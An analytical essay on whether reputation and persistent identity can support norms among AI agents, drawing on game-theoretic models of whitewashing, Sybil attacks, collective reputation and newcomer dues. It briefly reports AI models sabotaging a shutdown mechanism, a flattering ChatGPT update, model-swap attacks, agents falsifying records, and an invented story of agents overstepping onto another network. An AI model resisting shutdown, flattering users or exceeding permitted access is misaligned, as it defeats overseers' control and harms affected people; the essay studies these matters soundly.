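# Persistent identity and reputation as preconditions for norms among AI agents

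## Why norms depend on recognising who broke them

A norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group expect each other to follow, and that they enforce by treating violators worse. Examples include returning a borrowed tool and turning up for a job after taking the deposit. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, finds roughly this understanding across the social sciences, and notes that the sanctions are informal, such as gossip, ridicule, ostracism or blacklisting.

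Most of those sanctions work only if people can later tell who broke the rule. This is usually easy with humans but much harder with AI agents, which are programs that use trained models to carry out long tasks with little human oversight. An agent's operator can easily restart it, copy it or rename it, and people may then never connect a bad reputation to the party that earned it.

If a plumber in a small town collects a deposit and never comes back, the customer tells the neighbours, who then hire somebody else. This is a reputational sanction, in which future partners treat someone worse because of a known past act. It depends on an identifier, meaning a name, account, key or number by which others recognise someone (here the plumber's name and face). It also depends on a record, the stored history of acts and ratings attached to that identifier (here the neighbours' memories, or a page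 of online reviews).

A software agent might buy a translation from another agent on an online marketplace, pay in advance, and receive a few paragraphs of filler. The marketplace stores a low rating against the seller's account, and later buyers avoid that account. But the operator, the person or firm that runs the selling agent, can escape the bad rating more easily than a plumber, who would have to move house. The operator can close the account, open another, and have the same program selling translations again within minutes.

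### The temptation to cheat, and the partner who comes back

Game theorists usually study such trades through the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate (deliver what they promised) or to defect (cheat). Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, an economic analysis of online communities, use these payoffs:

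| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 for each | −1 for the player, 2 for the partner |
| Player defects | 2 for the player, −1 for the partner | 0 for each |

In a single meeting, a player scores higher by defecting, whatever the partner does. Defecting gives 2 instead of 1 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. Two players who both reason this way get 0 each, although they could have had 1 each by both cooperating.

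Suppose instead that the same two players meet again after each round with probability δ, and that each plays honestly until the other cheats, then cheats from then on. A player who stays honest can expect a total of 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). A player who cheats gets 2 now and 0 in every later round. Honesty is at least as good as cheating when 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, which means δ ≥ 1/2. With a 90% chance of meeting again, honesty is worth 10 and cheating is worth 2. With a 30% chance, honesty is worth only about 1.4, so cheating is better.

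When victims punish cheats themselves, enforcement does not depend on reputation. The victim already knows who cheated, unless the cheat returns under a new identity.

### Punishment by strangers

A great deal of trade takes place between parties who will never deal with each other again. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, built a model of medieval merchants around this problem. In its bleakest version the traders form two endless lines that move past each other in opposite directions, so that no pair meets twice and nobody knows anything of a partner's past. Everyone then cheats in every trade. (Under some other patterns of meeting, cooperation can survive even among anonymous players, though Milgrom and colleagues cite work that found such arrangements brittle.)

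The result reverses once traders know how their partners have behaved. Under the rule Milgrom and colleagues examine, merchants deal honestly, except that a merchant in good standing cheats any partner who broke the rule in the previous round. With the payoffs above, an offender gains 1 by cheating. In the next round he must deal honestly with a partner who cheats him, so he gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. If δ now stands for the weight a merchant puts on the next trade, merchants stay honest when 2δ ≥ 1. The threshold is 1/2 again, even though the punishment lasts only one round and comes from a stranger.

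The stranger has his own reasons to punish the offender. Cheating an offender who plays honestly earns him 2, and if he lets the offender off, he breaks the rule himself and becomes the next target. Friedman and Resnick get a matching figure for an online community with a full public history and names that nobody can change, where everyone can cooperate as long as no more than half the participants leave in each period.

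A public history of this kind has to record more than who cheated whom, because punishing a cheat looks exactly like cheating. To tell the two apart, a trader needs to know what the partner's previous partner had done, and so on back through earlier trades. No merchant at a large fair could keep track of all that.

In Milgrom and colleagues' solution, a judge keeps a much shorter record. Before a deal, each merchant pays the judge a fee to ask whether the other has an unpaid judgment against him. If they trade and one cheats, the victim can complain, at some further cost, but only if he enquired beforehand, which gives everyone a reason to enquire. The judge awards damages but cannot force the offender to pay. If the offender refuses, the judge records the refusal, and every later merchant who asks will decline to trade with him.

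The offender pays damages because the profits of future trade are worth more to him than the damages cost. In one of the paper's worked cases, cheating yields 2 and honest trade yields 1, as in the table above. An enquiry costs 0.5, a complaint costs 0.5, and half of whatever the offender hands over is lost in the transfer. Each future trade then nets only 0.5, so the whole future is worth 0.5δ/(1 − δ), which must be at least the 1 gained by cheating. Honest trade therefore requires a δ of about 0.67, compared with 0.5 if information were free and perfect. Reputation still works when information is expensive, but only if future trade matters more to the traders.

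The model drew on the fairs of Champagne, the great trading fairs of thirteenth-century Europe. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, re-examined the evidence on who enforced contracts there. They found that the supposed private judges were officials whom the counts of Champagne appointed, and that by the 1260s these officials could confiscate goods, levy fines and imprison people. The fairs are therefore poor evidence that a record alone can support long-distance trade, and the merchant court is best read as an example of what a record would have to do. Exclusion did play some part. In 1242–43, after Piacenzans had kidnapped and robbed merchants on their way to the fairs, the count threatened to ban every merchant from Piacenza until the victims were compensated. The threat applied to merchants by home town, which was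 presumably harder to fake than a personal name.

### The price of a fresh start

Traders in the merchant model cannot change their names. If a trader could, he would refuse to pay the damages and return to the next fair under a new name, and the judge would truthfully report no unpaid judgments against him.

Whitewashing means dropping an identifier with a bad record and returning as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick retell a 1998 report of a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. The group found her out. She then appeared in other groups, including one for survivors of sexual abuse, which banished her too. When last heard from, she was claiming to be dying of AIDS. Each group enforced its norm, but she lost very little because she could start again as a newcomer in another group.

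A little algebra shows how much a sanction can achieve against someone with this way out. Consider a party that has just broken a norm, and count everything it can expect to earn from the next round onwards. Let G be that sum if it had kept a good record, B the sum with the breach on its record, N the sum for a newcomer, and k the cost of a new identifier. Keeping the old name costs the offender G − B, which is the sanction. Starting afresh costs G − N + k. The offender will choose whichever is cheaper, so

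loss from a breach = the smaller of (G − B) and (G − N + k),

and the norm deters only when this loss is at least as large as the gain from the breach.

With the payoffs above and δ = 0.9, a good record is worth G = 9. If partners shun a known cheat for ever, B = 0. Cheating once gains 1, so a trader who cannot change names would lose 9 to gain 1, and stays honest. Now let new names be free and let everyone trust newcomers, so that k = 0 and N = 9. The loss drops to zero. Harsher punishment doesn't help, because even if B = −100, the cheat can take a new name and lose nothing. To deter cheating, the community must make starting again at least 1 worse than keeping a good record, either by charging a fee for new names or by treating newcomers worse. The proof in Friedman and Resnick's paper uses the same comparison: on average, established members must do enough better than newcomers that nobody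 gains by cheating and returning as a newcomer.

Free renaming does not remove all deterrence, because an offender with a good name still loses whatever advantage it had over a newcomer's. A pseudonym protects its user from that loss only until it earns a good reputation of its own. Brennan and Pettit (2004), in *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet*, give the example of Walter Scott, who already had a reputation as a poet when he published his first historical novel, *Waverley*, anonymously. Had the novel flopped, he could have gone back to poetry with his reputation intact. Once it had succeeded, "the author of *Waverley*" was also a name worth protecting, and a bad book published under it would have damaged its reputation.

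### Four conditions

The argument that norms need lasting names depends on four conditions: an agent must have a lasting name, an accurate record of its conduct, future dealings worth keeping, and a decision-maker that responds to the risk of losing them.

A lasting name makes it harder to escape a bad reputation by starting over. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out that states had to build legal identity, from the surnames the Qin dynasty imposed for tax and conscription to the modern registration of births and companies. Credit rating agencies could not function without legal identity. In September 2025, they judged that AI agents had no such infrastructure.

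The record has to include the breaches that occurred and no false ones. Victims do not always report breaches. eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback when a trade deserved it, apparently because users feared getting the same in return, as Friedman and Resnick explain. Hadfield and Koh warn that software agents might also erase or falsify their own records if the records are not built robustly. They cite theoretical work by Pei in which such manipulation always destroys cooperation among long-lived players, although players with intermediate lifespans can sometimes sustain cooperation.

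The δ in the calculations represents how much the future matters to an agent. An agent that exists for one job has almost no future of its own, so it has no later work to lose from a bad rating, though its operator may be in a different position.

The models all assume the last condition, that the party choosing whether to cheat also bears the later loss and weighs it against the gain from cheating. This is a fair first approximation for a merchant. Whether it holds for an AI agent is an open question because, as Hadfield and Koh stress, developers cannot be sure what a trained system is optimising. A sanction might leave an agent's conduct unchanged however much it lowers the agent's future earnings.

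Renaming separates an agent from its bad record, which stays with the old identifier. Restarting can erase an agent's memory of the act it is sanctioned for, leaving it nothing to learn from. Copying lets an operator run one trained model as many instances, each with its own context and memory, so a sanction against one does not stop the others from operating.

Many copies under many names also make another fraud possible, the Sybil attack, in which one party runs many identifiers that pass for independent parties. The operator of the bad translation agent might open twenty more accounts, have each of them buy a translation, and collect twenty favourable reviews. Unlike a whitewasher, who needs only one name at a time to escape a true record, a Sybil attacker uses many names at once and can create a false record without ever abandoning an account. Tying every rating permanently to its account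 would not prevent this, because the ratings themselves came from the seller. Holding several names becomes harmful when other people take the names for separate parties and give weight to their agreement. Scott kept his poetry and his novels apart, but he did not count as two independent witnesses to anything.

### Norms that hold without the threat

Some people would not cheat a stranger in a town they will never visit again. Bicchieri describes norms that people have internalised so deeply that guilt or shame at the thought of breaking them replaces outside enforcement, and she reserves the word "moral" for norms that people follow whatever others do. Brennan and Pettit add that people dislike being thought badly of, so they behave better in front of observers, even ones who will never recognise them again. People also have little reason to break some rules, such as which side of the road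 to drive on. An AI model that its developers had successfully trained to do honest work might do it under any name, even if the marketplace kept no record of its conduct.

The argument from lasting names applies only to norms that enough members of a group would break if doing so had no consequences for them, which excludes all of these cases. There is reason to think that this class of norms is large. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) reviews the older theory that socialisation makes external sanctions unnecessary, and finds that the experimental evidence does not support it as a general account. People's beliefs about what is right often fail to predict what they do, and their beliefs about what others expect of them predict it better. Bicchieri reports that even beliefs acquired in childhood, such as those about honesty, tend to be uncorrelated with behaviour.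 She also notes that players in repeated social dilemmas cooperate by default at first, but that cooperation falls steeply once they realise how much they lose by it.

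## Which part of an AI agent a reputation can attach to

A human name refers to a single person who did something, remembers it, could lose money over it and will decide what to do next time. In an AI agent, different parts fill these roles. When the translation agent delivered filler, the buyer's bad rating went on a marketplace account, but the text came from a running program that used a model trained by one company, instructions written by another, and perhaps notes saved from earlier jobs.

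A rating works as a sanction only if it attaches to something that lasts until the next deal and that other people can recognise. That thing's past conduct should also predict its future conduct, and punishing it should affect whatever chose the act. None of the six obvious candidates does well on all four criteria.

| Candidate | Does it last? | Can others recognise it? | Does its record predict conduct? | Does punishing it reach what chose the act? |
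|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account or key | As long as the operator keeps it | Easily | Only while the same program stays behind it | Only through the operator's lost income |
| Running instance | Often for minutes | Rarely | Little beyond what the model and instructions predict | Only if it is still running and learns of the penalty |
| Stored memory | Until someone edits or deletes it | Rarely | Partly | Only if the memory includes the penalty |
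| Software and instructions | Until the next update | Rarely | Strongly | Through the operator, who can rewrite them |
| Model | Months or years | With difficulty | Strongly, across all copies | Through the developer, who can retrain it |
| Operator | Usually years | Only if someone has checked who it is | Partly | It reaches whoever chose the set-up, but not the individual act |

Existing reputation systems mostly rate accounts, because accounts are what marketplace operators can see. One example is ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registers of AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain. *AgentValve* (2026) describes how agents register an identity in one part of the system and another part collects feedback about them. The standard's contracts have run on Ethereum's main network since January 2026. An account like this, or a cryptographic key (a secret number its holder uses to sign messages),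 can prove that the same party controls it today as last month, but not which program that party is running. A penalty on the account also doesn't necessarily hurt anyone, because its holder may be able to abandon it and open a new one. This practice, called whitewashing, is the starting point of *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic analysis of agent markets.

The running instance is the closest thing to a culprit, since its computation produced the filler, but it is hard to identify. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, a law article on telling AI agents apart, note that one conversation with a language model can jump between chips in different parts of the world. The instance may also end when the job does. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports from a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes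 internet standards, that software identifiers have often blurred the difference between a program and one running copy of it. Her example is an agent that creates a subagent for part of a task. A service that deals with the subagent may need to check what the subagent is permitted to do, which is different from identifying its software.

Stored memory is also the main way an agent can learn that an earlier act led to a penalty, unless someone retrains the model or rewrites its instructions. But the operator can usually edit this memory, and outsiders rarely see it.

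The model and its instructions together best predict an agent's conduct. Arbel and colleagues list six sources of an agent's goals: the training data, the rewards that developers use to instil good behaviour, further training on tasks with checkable answers, the standing instructions, the user's request, and the environment. The developer largely controls the first three, while those who deploy and use the agent have more control over the rest. A model that has dealt honestly in a thousand sales may therefore cheat in the next one if its new operator tells it to.

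### When the parts come apart

Suppose the operator erases the translation agent's memory and changes nothing else. The bad rating stays on the account, but buyers cannot tell from outside whether it still applies. It does if the model or the instructions caused the filler, because both are still in place. If the cause was a saved note that this client never checks the work, the erasure has fixed the fault and the rating is out of date.

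Erasure can also weaken a sanction before anyone imposes it. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of human personalities, conjectures that an agent that knows the consequences it faces are reversible, and can act on that knowledge, will stop behaving like one whose consequences are permanent. The paper adds that the conjecture could fail because agents might easily imitate the caution of someone with a lot to lose. The conjecture also applies only to an agent that has information about its own resets and has goals or commitments that the consequences affect. An operator who resets an agent after every job therefore removes the agent's own reason to care about ratings only if the agent can tell that this is happening.

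Replacing the model under the same account does more damage to the record. Old ratings may be too harsh for a better model, or lure others into trusting a worse one. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who registers a valid identifier, builds up a high reputation and then secretly swaps in a malicious model. As a defence, the paper proposes tying together a fingerprint of the model, a fingerprint of its measured behaviour, a cryptographic key, and a signed link to the human who delegated authority to the agent. A mismatch between the registered model and the observed behaviour would expose the swap, but only after the new model has acted, so it may harm others before it is detected.

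Gradual replacement is harder to deal with than a sudden swap. Arbel and colleagues compare it to the Ship of Theseus, whose crew replaces every plank during the voyage. An agent might get new weights in March, revised instructions in April and a different memory by June, with no obvious day on which its old ratings stop applying. A marketplace could store the model version and date with each rating so that buyers could at least give less weight to the oldest ones.

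If an operator splits a well-rated agent into a hundred copies, the old record at first predicts each copy's behavior as well as it predicted the original's, because each has the same model, instructions and memory. The copies will diverge as their memories fill with different jobs. Splitting can also weaken the deterrent against cheating. In the earlier trading example with δ = 0.9, a good name was worth 9 and cheating once gained 1. If each copy gets its own account with the inherited rating, and the hundred accounts share the trade that one account used to do, each name is worth only 0.09, so the operator gains by cheating even if it loses that name. Keeping all hundred copies under one name would preserve the deterrent, as would telling buyers that the hundred accounts belong together.

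A merger raises the reverse problem. If an agent with a spotless record merges with one that cheated, and the merged agent keeps only the spotless record, the merger is another form of whitewashing. Averaging the two records would hide the cheating among a large number of honest deals. Buyers would learn more from seeing both records and a note of which parts of each agent survived the merger. If the new agent runs on the cheat's model and instructions and has only some harmless memories from the other agent, the cheat's record is the more relevant one.

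When an operator sells an account, the ratings still describe the seller's model, instructions and willingness to check the work, all of which can change in a day. The buyer may still have a reason to behave well, having paid for the name, but that reason depends on the market for names and not on the conduct the ratings describe.

So the account's record survives in all five cases, whether or not it still describes the agent using the account. Prediction and deterrence seem to require different records. To predict how the next deal will go, a buyer needs the history of the model and instructions now in use. To deter cheating, a community needs a record that can hurt someone, and of the six candidates only the operator reliably has money to lose.

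### Who did it, and how many of them were there?

Arbel and colleagues use "thin identity" to mean linking an AI's action to a responsible human or firm, and "thick identity" to mean separating AI agents from one another as lasting units with stable goals of their own.

They illustrate both with an invented story set in 2030. A householder accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up the home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on another company's model, and works with a group of small, cheap agents that examine the router and nearby access points. The home-automation system joins in, and the small agents consult an outside network-mapping service. Three months later, two FBI agents visit because the house has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The activity is traced to an agent that called itself "Claude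 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" and that nobody now claims. The small agents no longer exist, and the surviving assistants all report that they kept to the householder's instructions.

The thin question is which human is behind the mystery agent. The label does not answer this, since any customer of the developer could have started such a copy, and another program could have been using the same name. The agent might have worked for the householder, the mapping service or a stranger. Arbel and colleagues add that everyone involved, even people who did nothing malicious, has a motive to keep the answer obscure because they all risk liability. Keeping it obscure is also easy, since starting another instance takes far less effort than stealing a human identity.

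The thick question is how many agents took part. The original assistant and its seventeen copies might be eighteen agents or one, depending on whether they pursue separate goals. Arbel and colleagues illustrate why this matters with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes, and only punishing both will work. Whoever assigns the blame has to work out who shares goals with whom, and can't do that from names or bodies.

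There is a little evidence about what language models treat as themselves. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments from July 2025 in which Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether models would interfere with a command to shut them down. OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of the model itself. Several models resisted more when the researchers wrote that this was the only copy and would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend something like self-interest to their copies. That is possible, but the evidence is too weak to be a good basis for deciding whom to punish. Changing the wording to "the machine" affected only o3 among the models tested, and a model may react to a dramatic sentence in its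 instructions without having a settled view of what counts as itself.

Not everyone thinks the thick question needs an answer. Arbel and colleagues cite Balkin (2015), in *The Path of Robotics Law*, for the view that the key question for law is "how to allocate rights and duties among *human beings*" when machines cause benefits or injuries. On this view, the law should find the right person and hold that person liable. In his abstract, posted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Balkin attributes the difficulty of doing this to "emergent" behaviour, meaning that people may be unable to predict what such systems will do.

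Arbel and colleagues reply that liability for humans will often fail. The responsible person may be abroad, dead, penniless or impossible to find. Even a careful owner who can pay may have no practical way to prevent the harm. They imagine that a Wal-Mart employee murders several people and the law can punish only Wal-Mart. Suing the company makes sense if a manager ordered the killings or ignored obvious warnings. In most cases, though, the company did not know what the employee planned and could not have watched him constantly, while the employee could have prevented the murders simply by not committing them. An AI agent, they argue, is like the employee. It makes many decisions that no human reviews, and using it would be pointless if a human had to review them all.

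The analogy has two weaknesses. First, operators and developers can put an AI agent through something close to ten thousand simulated shifts and read a transcript of nearly everything it did at work. Wal-Mart can't do this with its applicants and employees, so it has fewer means of prevention. Second, a court can take away an employee's savings and liberty, but a translation instance has neither and would need something to lose before any penalty could affect it. Arbel and colleagues accept this second point and propose an "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity that AI agents would run and whose assets a court could seize.

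One of their own examples of unintended behaviour also fits Balkin's view fairly well. In April 2025 an update to ChatGPT made it flatter users to a dangerous degree, although nobody at OpenAI had asked for that. OpenAI had a reputation to protect, so when people complained it withdrew the update within days, and the model itself did not need to care. Thin identity is probably enough for failures like this, which people notice quickly and can trace to a firm able to fix them. It helps much less with the unidentified agent in the router story, where the harm surfaced three months late and the cause lay somewhere in the interactions between several companies' systems.

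### Reputations that belong to a group

A buyer who cannot tell the copies apart can still judge them as a group, much as people judge an unfamiliar wine by its region. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) models such judgements. Outsiders observe a member's own record imperfectly, so they use both that record and the group's past behaviour to predict what the member will do.

The working-paper version, Tirole (1993), sets the model out in full. In each period an agent meets a new partner, who offers either a valuable job that requires trust or a lesser job in which cheating does less harm. Some agents are always honest and some always cheat. The rest are opportunists, who cheat when it pays. If an agent has cheated before, there is some chance x that the partner finds out. (Tirole lets this chance rise with the number of past offences, and holds it constant in the simpler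 version used here.) An opportunist who expects a clean record to bring the better job stays honest when

G ≤ xδ(B − b),

where G is the gain from cheating, B − b is the extra value of the better job, and δ is the weight on the next period, including the chance of still being around. With x = 0.5 and δ = 0.85, the better job has to be worth at least 2.4 times the gain from cheating.

The same group can settle into either of two patterns. Suppose that 20% of agents are always honest, 10% always cheat and 70% are opportunists, that 90% of agents stay from one period to the next, and that x = 0.5. If the opportunists behave honestly, an agent with no known offence has a 94% chance of being trustworthy. If they cheat, that chance falls to 31%, because so many offenders have escaped notice. A partner who wants better than even odds will offer such an agent the good job only in the first case.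 Once partners refuse everyone, an opportunist gains nothing from a clean record and might as well cheat, so the partners are right to keep refusing.

Tirole then considers a single period in which everybody cheats. Under some conditions, chiefly slow replacement of members, the group never recovers. Newcomers have not cheated, but partners cannot tell how long anyone has been there, so they suspect every member. Newcomers would gain nothing from honesty for many periods, so they cheat too, and the next cohort faces the same suspicion. In the published abstract, Tirole calls this an "original sin of their elders".

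He applies the same reasoning to firms. A car buyer doesn't know who tightened the bolts, and can only stop buying the brand. The manufacturer knows more about its workers and can fire the careless ones, so the buyer punishes the firm and the firm punishes the individual. Firing works differently for AI agents. A fired worker's replacement is a different person, who may well be more careful. If an operator ends a bad instance and starts another from the same model with the same instructions, the replacement is in effect the same worker. To discipline its agents, the operator has to change the model, the instructions or the checks on the output.

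Recovery could be easier for an AI developer, though. Tirole suggests that a firm with a ruined reputation may have to fire everyone, honest workers included, if it can afford to. A developer can replace a faulty model for all its customers quickly and at modest cost. Buyers will drop their suspicion only if they can verify that the new model is really different, because a developer could instead rename the old model and whitewash every copy at once.

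A firm's name can also outlive everyone who works under it, which gives the firm a long future even when its staff have a short one. The online summary *Kreps (1990)* (2016) describes a model by the economist David Kreps in which each seller does business for a single period. With the earlier payoffs of 1 for honesty and 2 for cheating, such a seller would always cheat. Kreps adds a trade name that each seller buys for a price p and can resell for p at the end of the period if nobody has cheated under it. Honesty then yields −p + 1 + p = 1 and cheating yields 2 − p, so sellers stay honest whenever p is greater than 1.

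This looks promising for AI instances, which are often as short-lived as Kreps's sellers. But his sellers put their own money into the name and lose it if they cheat. An instance has normally paid nothing for the operator's brand and will receive nothing when the operator sells it. The brand gives the operator a reason to behave well, but the operator still needs another way to discipline the instance. The summary also lists objections to the model itself, including that the good outcome depends only on shared belief. If buyers expect abuse, they never trust, so the name is worthless and no seller has a reason to protect it.

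### One breach, a thousand copies

Copies of one model are more alike than any group of people, which makes a shared record unusually informative. Suppose that a new model is either reliable, breaking its promises in 1% of deals, or unreliable, breaking them in 20%. Buyers begin with even odds. Then one copy breaches its first deal. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the probability that the model is unreliable becomes

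(0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 95%.

If all copies run with the same instructions, that figure applies to all of them, including those that have never made a sale. After the breach, a buyer expects any given copy to fail in 19.1% of deals, up from 10.5%.

One person's breach is much weaker evidence about another person. Suppose a second worker shares the first one's character with probability r, and is otherwise equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, regardless of the first. After the first worker's breach, the second is unreliable with probability 0.95r + 0.5(1 − r). This is 59% if the two have only a little in common, say r = 0.2, and 95% if they are identical copies, for which r = 1. One copy's conduct may therefore be the best available basis for predicting another's, but judging a stranger by his compatriots' conduct is a poor guess and often unjust.

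Copies also build up a record much faster. A human translator who completes five jobs a week needs about four years to reach a thousand. A thousand copies of a model can complete that many in an afternoon, with around 10 breaches if the model is reliable and around 200 if it is unreliable. With that many jobs, no single breach matters much. One breach is about as strong evidence of unreliability as 14 clean deals are of reliability, so buyers should judge the model reliable if breaches are well below 6.6% of the total and unreliable if they are well above.

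The calculation treats each breach as separate evidence, which is sometimes wrong for copies of the same model. If a hundred copies receive the same oddly formatted document and all fail in the same way, buyers have learned of only one fault. A marketplace that counted every failure separately would judge the model unreliable too quickly.

Pooling misleads more seriously when operators instruct the same model differently, because the shared record can then be wrong about every one of them. Suppose ten operators each make the same number of deals. Nine use the model carefully and breach in 1% of deals, while the tenth tells it to skip all checks and breaches in 20%. The pooled rate is 2.9%, so the model looks reliable and buyers get no warning about the tenth operator. If five of the ten are careless instead, the pooled rate rises to 10.5%, and buyers avoid all ten, including the five careful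 ones.

Separate records for each combination of model, operator and kind of work would avoid this. *AgentReputation* (2026), a proposed reputation system for agents in software engineering, would tie each agent's reputation to the context in which the agent earned it. But each record would be shorter. On the figures above, an agent with five clean deals and no other history still has a 26% chance of being unreliable. Buyers could start with the pooled record and let the operator's own results outweigh it as they accumulate.

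A shared record may predict the behavior of copies very well and still give each copy almost no reason to behave. Suppose a breach brings a gain of 1 but makes buyers warier of all thousand copies, so that each expects to earn 0.05 less in future. The group loses 50, but the instance that cheated loses only 0.05, or nothing if it shuts down after the job. An operator running ten of the copies loses 0.5 and still comes out ahead. It would have to run more than twenty to lose more than it gained. Only the developer is exposed to most of the damage, because it earns money from every copy.

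Economists call this free-riding, and it affects human groups too. *The Benefit of Collective Reputation* (Neeman, Ory and Yu, 2016) studies firms that sell under a common brand, such as the name of a wine region. Each firm's effort affects the shared reputation less than it would affect the firm's own, so each is tempted to leave the effort to others. But the paper finds that a shared brand can strengthen incentives when a single bad product nearly proves that its maker is incompetent. In that case, a firm with its own brand may give up after one failure, because customers will no longer believe it is competent. Under a shared brand, customers know that the other members may be competent, so the failure does less damage and further effort is still worthwhile. This result requires that the brand's starting reputation is low and that the firms do not care too much about the future.

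That benefit mostly disappears for copies of one model under one set of instructions. Neeman and colleagues assume that each firm's competence is independent of the others', so when one firm fails, the rest may still be competent. Identical copies share the same competence, so when one fails, there is no reason to expect better from the rest. The benefit might survive among different operators of the same model, since their care and instructions vary, but those operators would also have the usual temptation to free-ride on each other's good conduct.

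## What a community loses when names can be changed for free

A community that cannot recognise returning offenders can still protect itself by distrusting everyone new, but many newcomers will have done nothing wrong. Friedman and Resnick describe an online support group of about 400 parents of premature babies, where a girl who said she was 15 deceived the members for months. Once they found out, the parents agreed to give a coordinator evidence that their babies were premature. Many members stopped posting, and the suspicion put some newcomers off.

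The economic model in the same paper gives the minimum loss for a community whose members can change names freely. The loss is modest if members stay for a long time and much larger if they soon leave. Many AI agents exist for a single job, so their communities may face the larger loss.

### Punishing one offender, or everyone

In each round of the model, a large number of players are paired at random to play the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, with payoffs of 1 each for honest trade, 2 for cheating an honest partner and −1 for the victim. After each round, a fixed share α of the players (the turnover rate) leave for good, and the same number of new players replace them. A player stays for 1/α rounds on average, or ten rounds if α = 0.1. Players don't know which round will be their last, so they can't plan to cheat in it.

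Everyone can look up the full history of every name, including what its past partners had done. But a player can freely take a new name before any round, and the others cannot tell a player who has just changed names from a real newcomer.

With a small probability ε, a player also cheats by mistake when he means to cooperate, or the reverse. Friedman and Resnick give the example of an online backgammon player whose connection drops while he is losing, which looks to his opponent like bad sportsmanship.

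If nobody could change names, the rule from the merchant model would keep almost everyone honest. Under this rule, players cheat anyone who broke it in the last round and cooperate with everybody else, including newcomers. The chance of staying for another round, 1 − α, replaces δ, so the rule works as long as α ≤ 1/2. Mistakes do little harm because each one gets only one player punished for one round. For α below 0.3 and ε below 0.1, the average payoff is at least 1 − 2ε, so if players make mistakes 1% of the time, the group loses at most 2% of what it could have earned.

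This rule fails once names are free, because an offender can return as a newcomer.

The community could instead punish everyone, with all players cheating forever once anyone has cheated. A new name then gives no protection, and if α ≤ 1/2 and nobody ever slips, everyone stays honest. But a single mistake ends cooperation permanently. In a group of 1,000 where each player slips on average once in 1,000 rounds, there is a 63% chance that somebody slips in the first round. A more forgiving version, in which the group cheats for a few rounds and then starts afresh, doesn't help much in a large group because somebody slips in almost every round. Friedman and Resnick also remark that if one malicious act could bring down a social order, it is hard to imagine that nobody would do it for fun.

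### Making newcomers pay

The remaining option is to make a new name worth less than an old one with a clean record. Newcomers must accept worse terms, called dues, until they have a record. When people traded cards for the game *Magic* online, the trader without an established reputation used to send his card first and risk getting nothing back. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but send goods to an established buyer at once.

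In the model, newcomers' dues consist of being cheated. A public random signal selects a share q of the rounds. In those rounds, veterans (players whose names have a clean history) cheat any newcomer they meet, and the newcomer has to cooperate anyway. In every other meeting between players in good standing, both cooperate. Everyone cheats a player who has broken these rules under their current name, so that player does best to drop the name and start again.

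To see how large q has to be, take a player who cheats when the rules call for cooperation. Cheating gains 1, whatever the partner does. With probability 1 − α the offender is still around in the next round and returns as a newcomer. If that is a round with dues, the loss depends on whom the offender meets:

- With probability 1 − α the partner is a veteran, who cheats. The offender gets −1, where a veteran would have got 1, so the loss is 2.
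- With probability α the partner is another newcomer, who cooperates. The offender gets 1, where a veteran would have collected dues and got 2, so the loss is 1.

The expected loss in a round with dues is therefore 2(1 − α) + α = 2 − α, and cheating doesn't pay if

(1 − α) × q × (2 − α) ≥ 1.

The smallest q that works is 1/((1 − α)(2 − α)). The same condition keeps newcomers cooperating while veterans cheat them. A newcomer who cheated back would save 1 but have to start again as a newcomer in the next round.

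Dues reduce the group's total payoff because each act of cheating lowers the pair's combined payoff by 1. Veterans who meet newcomers make up a share α(1 − α) of all players, and they cheat in a share q of rounds. In a large group with very few mistakes, the average loss per player per round is therefore α(1 − α)q, which simplifies to α/(2 − α).

| Turnover rate α | Average number of meetings | Share of rounds with dues (q) | Average loss |
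|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 | 52% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 58% | 5.3% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 76% | 14.3% |

Over a whole stay, a player loses about the same amount to dues in all three cases, between 0.51 and 0.57, or roughly half the profit from one honest deal. The percentages differ because a player who stays for fifty meetings spreads that loss over many more deals than a player who stays for four. Newcomers also recover part of what they lose by later collecting dues from others. With α = 0.1, a newcomer can expect to lose 1.05 in the first meeting compared with honest trade, and to recover half of that later.

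As the turnover rate α rises, veterans must demand dues more often. The frequency q reaches its maximum of 1 when (1 − α)(2 − α) = 1, or α = (3 − √5)/2 ≈ 0.38. If players stay for fewer than 2.6 meetings on average, a cheat gains more than they lose in dues, even if every veteran demands dues in every round. Permanent names can keep players honest down to an average of two meetings.

### Why no other rule does much better

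Friedman and Resnick prove that when renaming is free, no rule can avoid the loss that dues impose on the innocent, at least for α below 0.3. When the group is large and mistakes are rare, no equilibrium (a set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing alone) has an average payoff noticeably above 1 − α/(2 − α). With permanent names, the loss shrinks towards zero as mistakes become rarer, so the loss of α/(2 − α) is due to free renaming itself.

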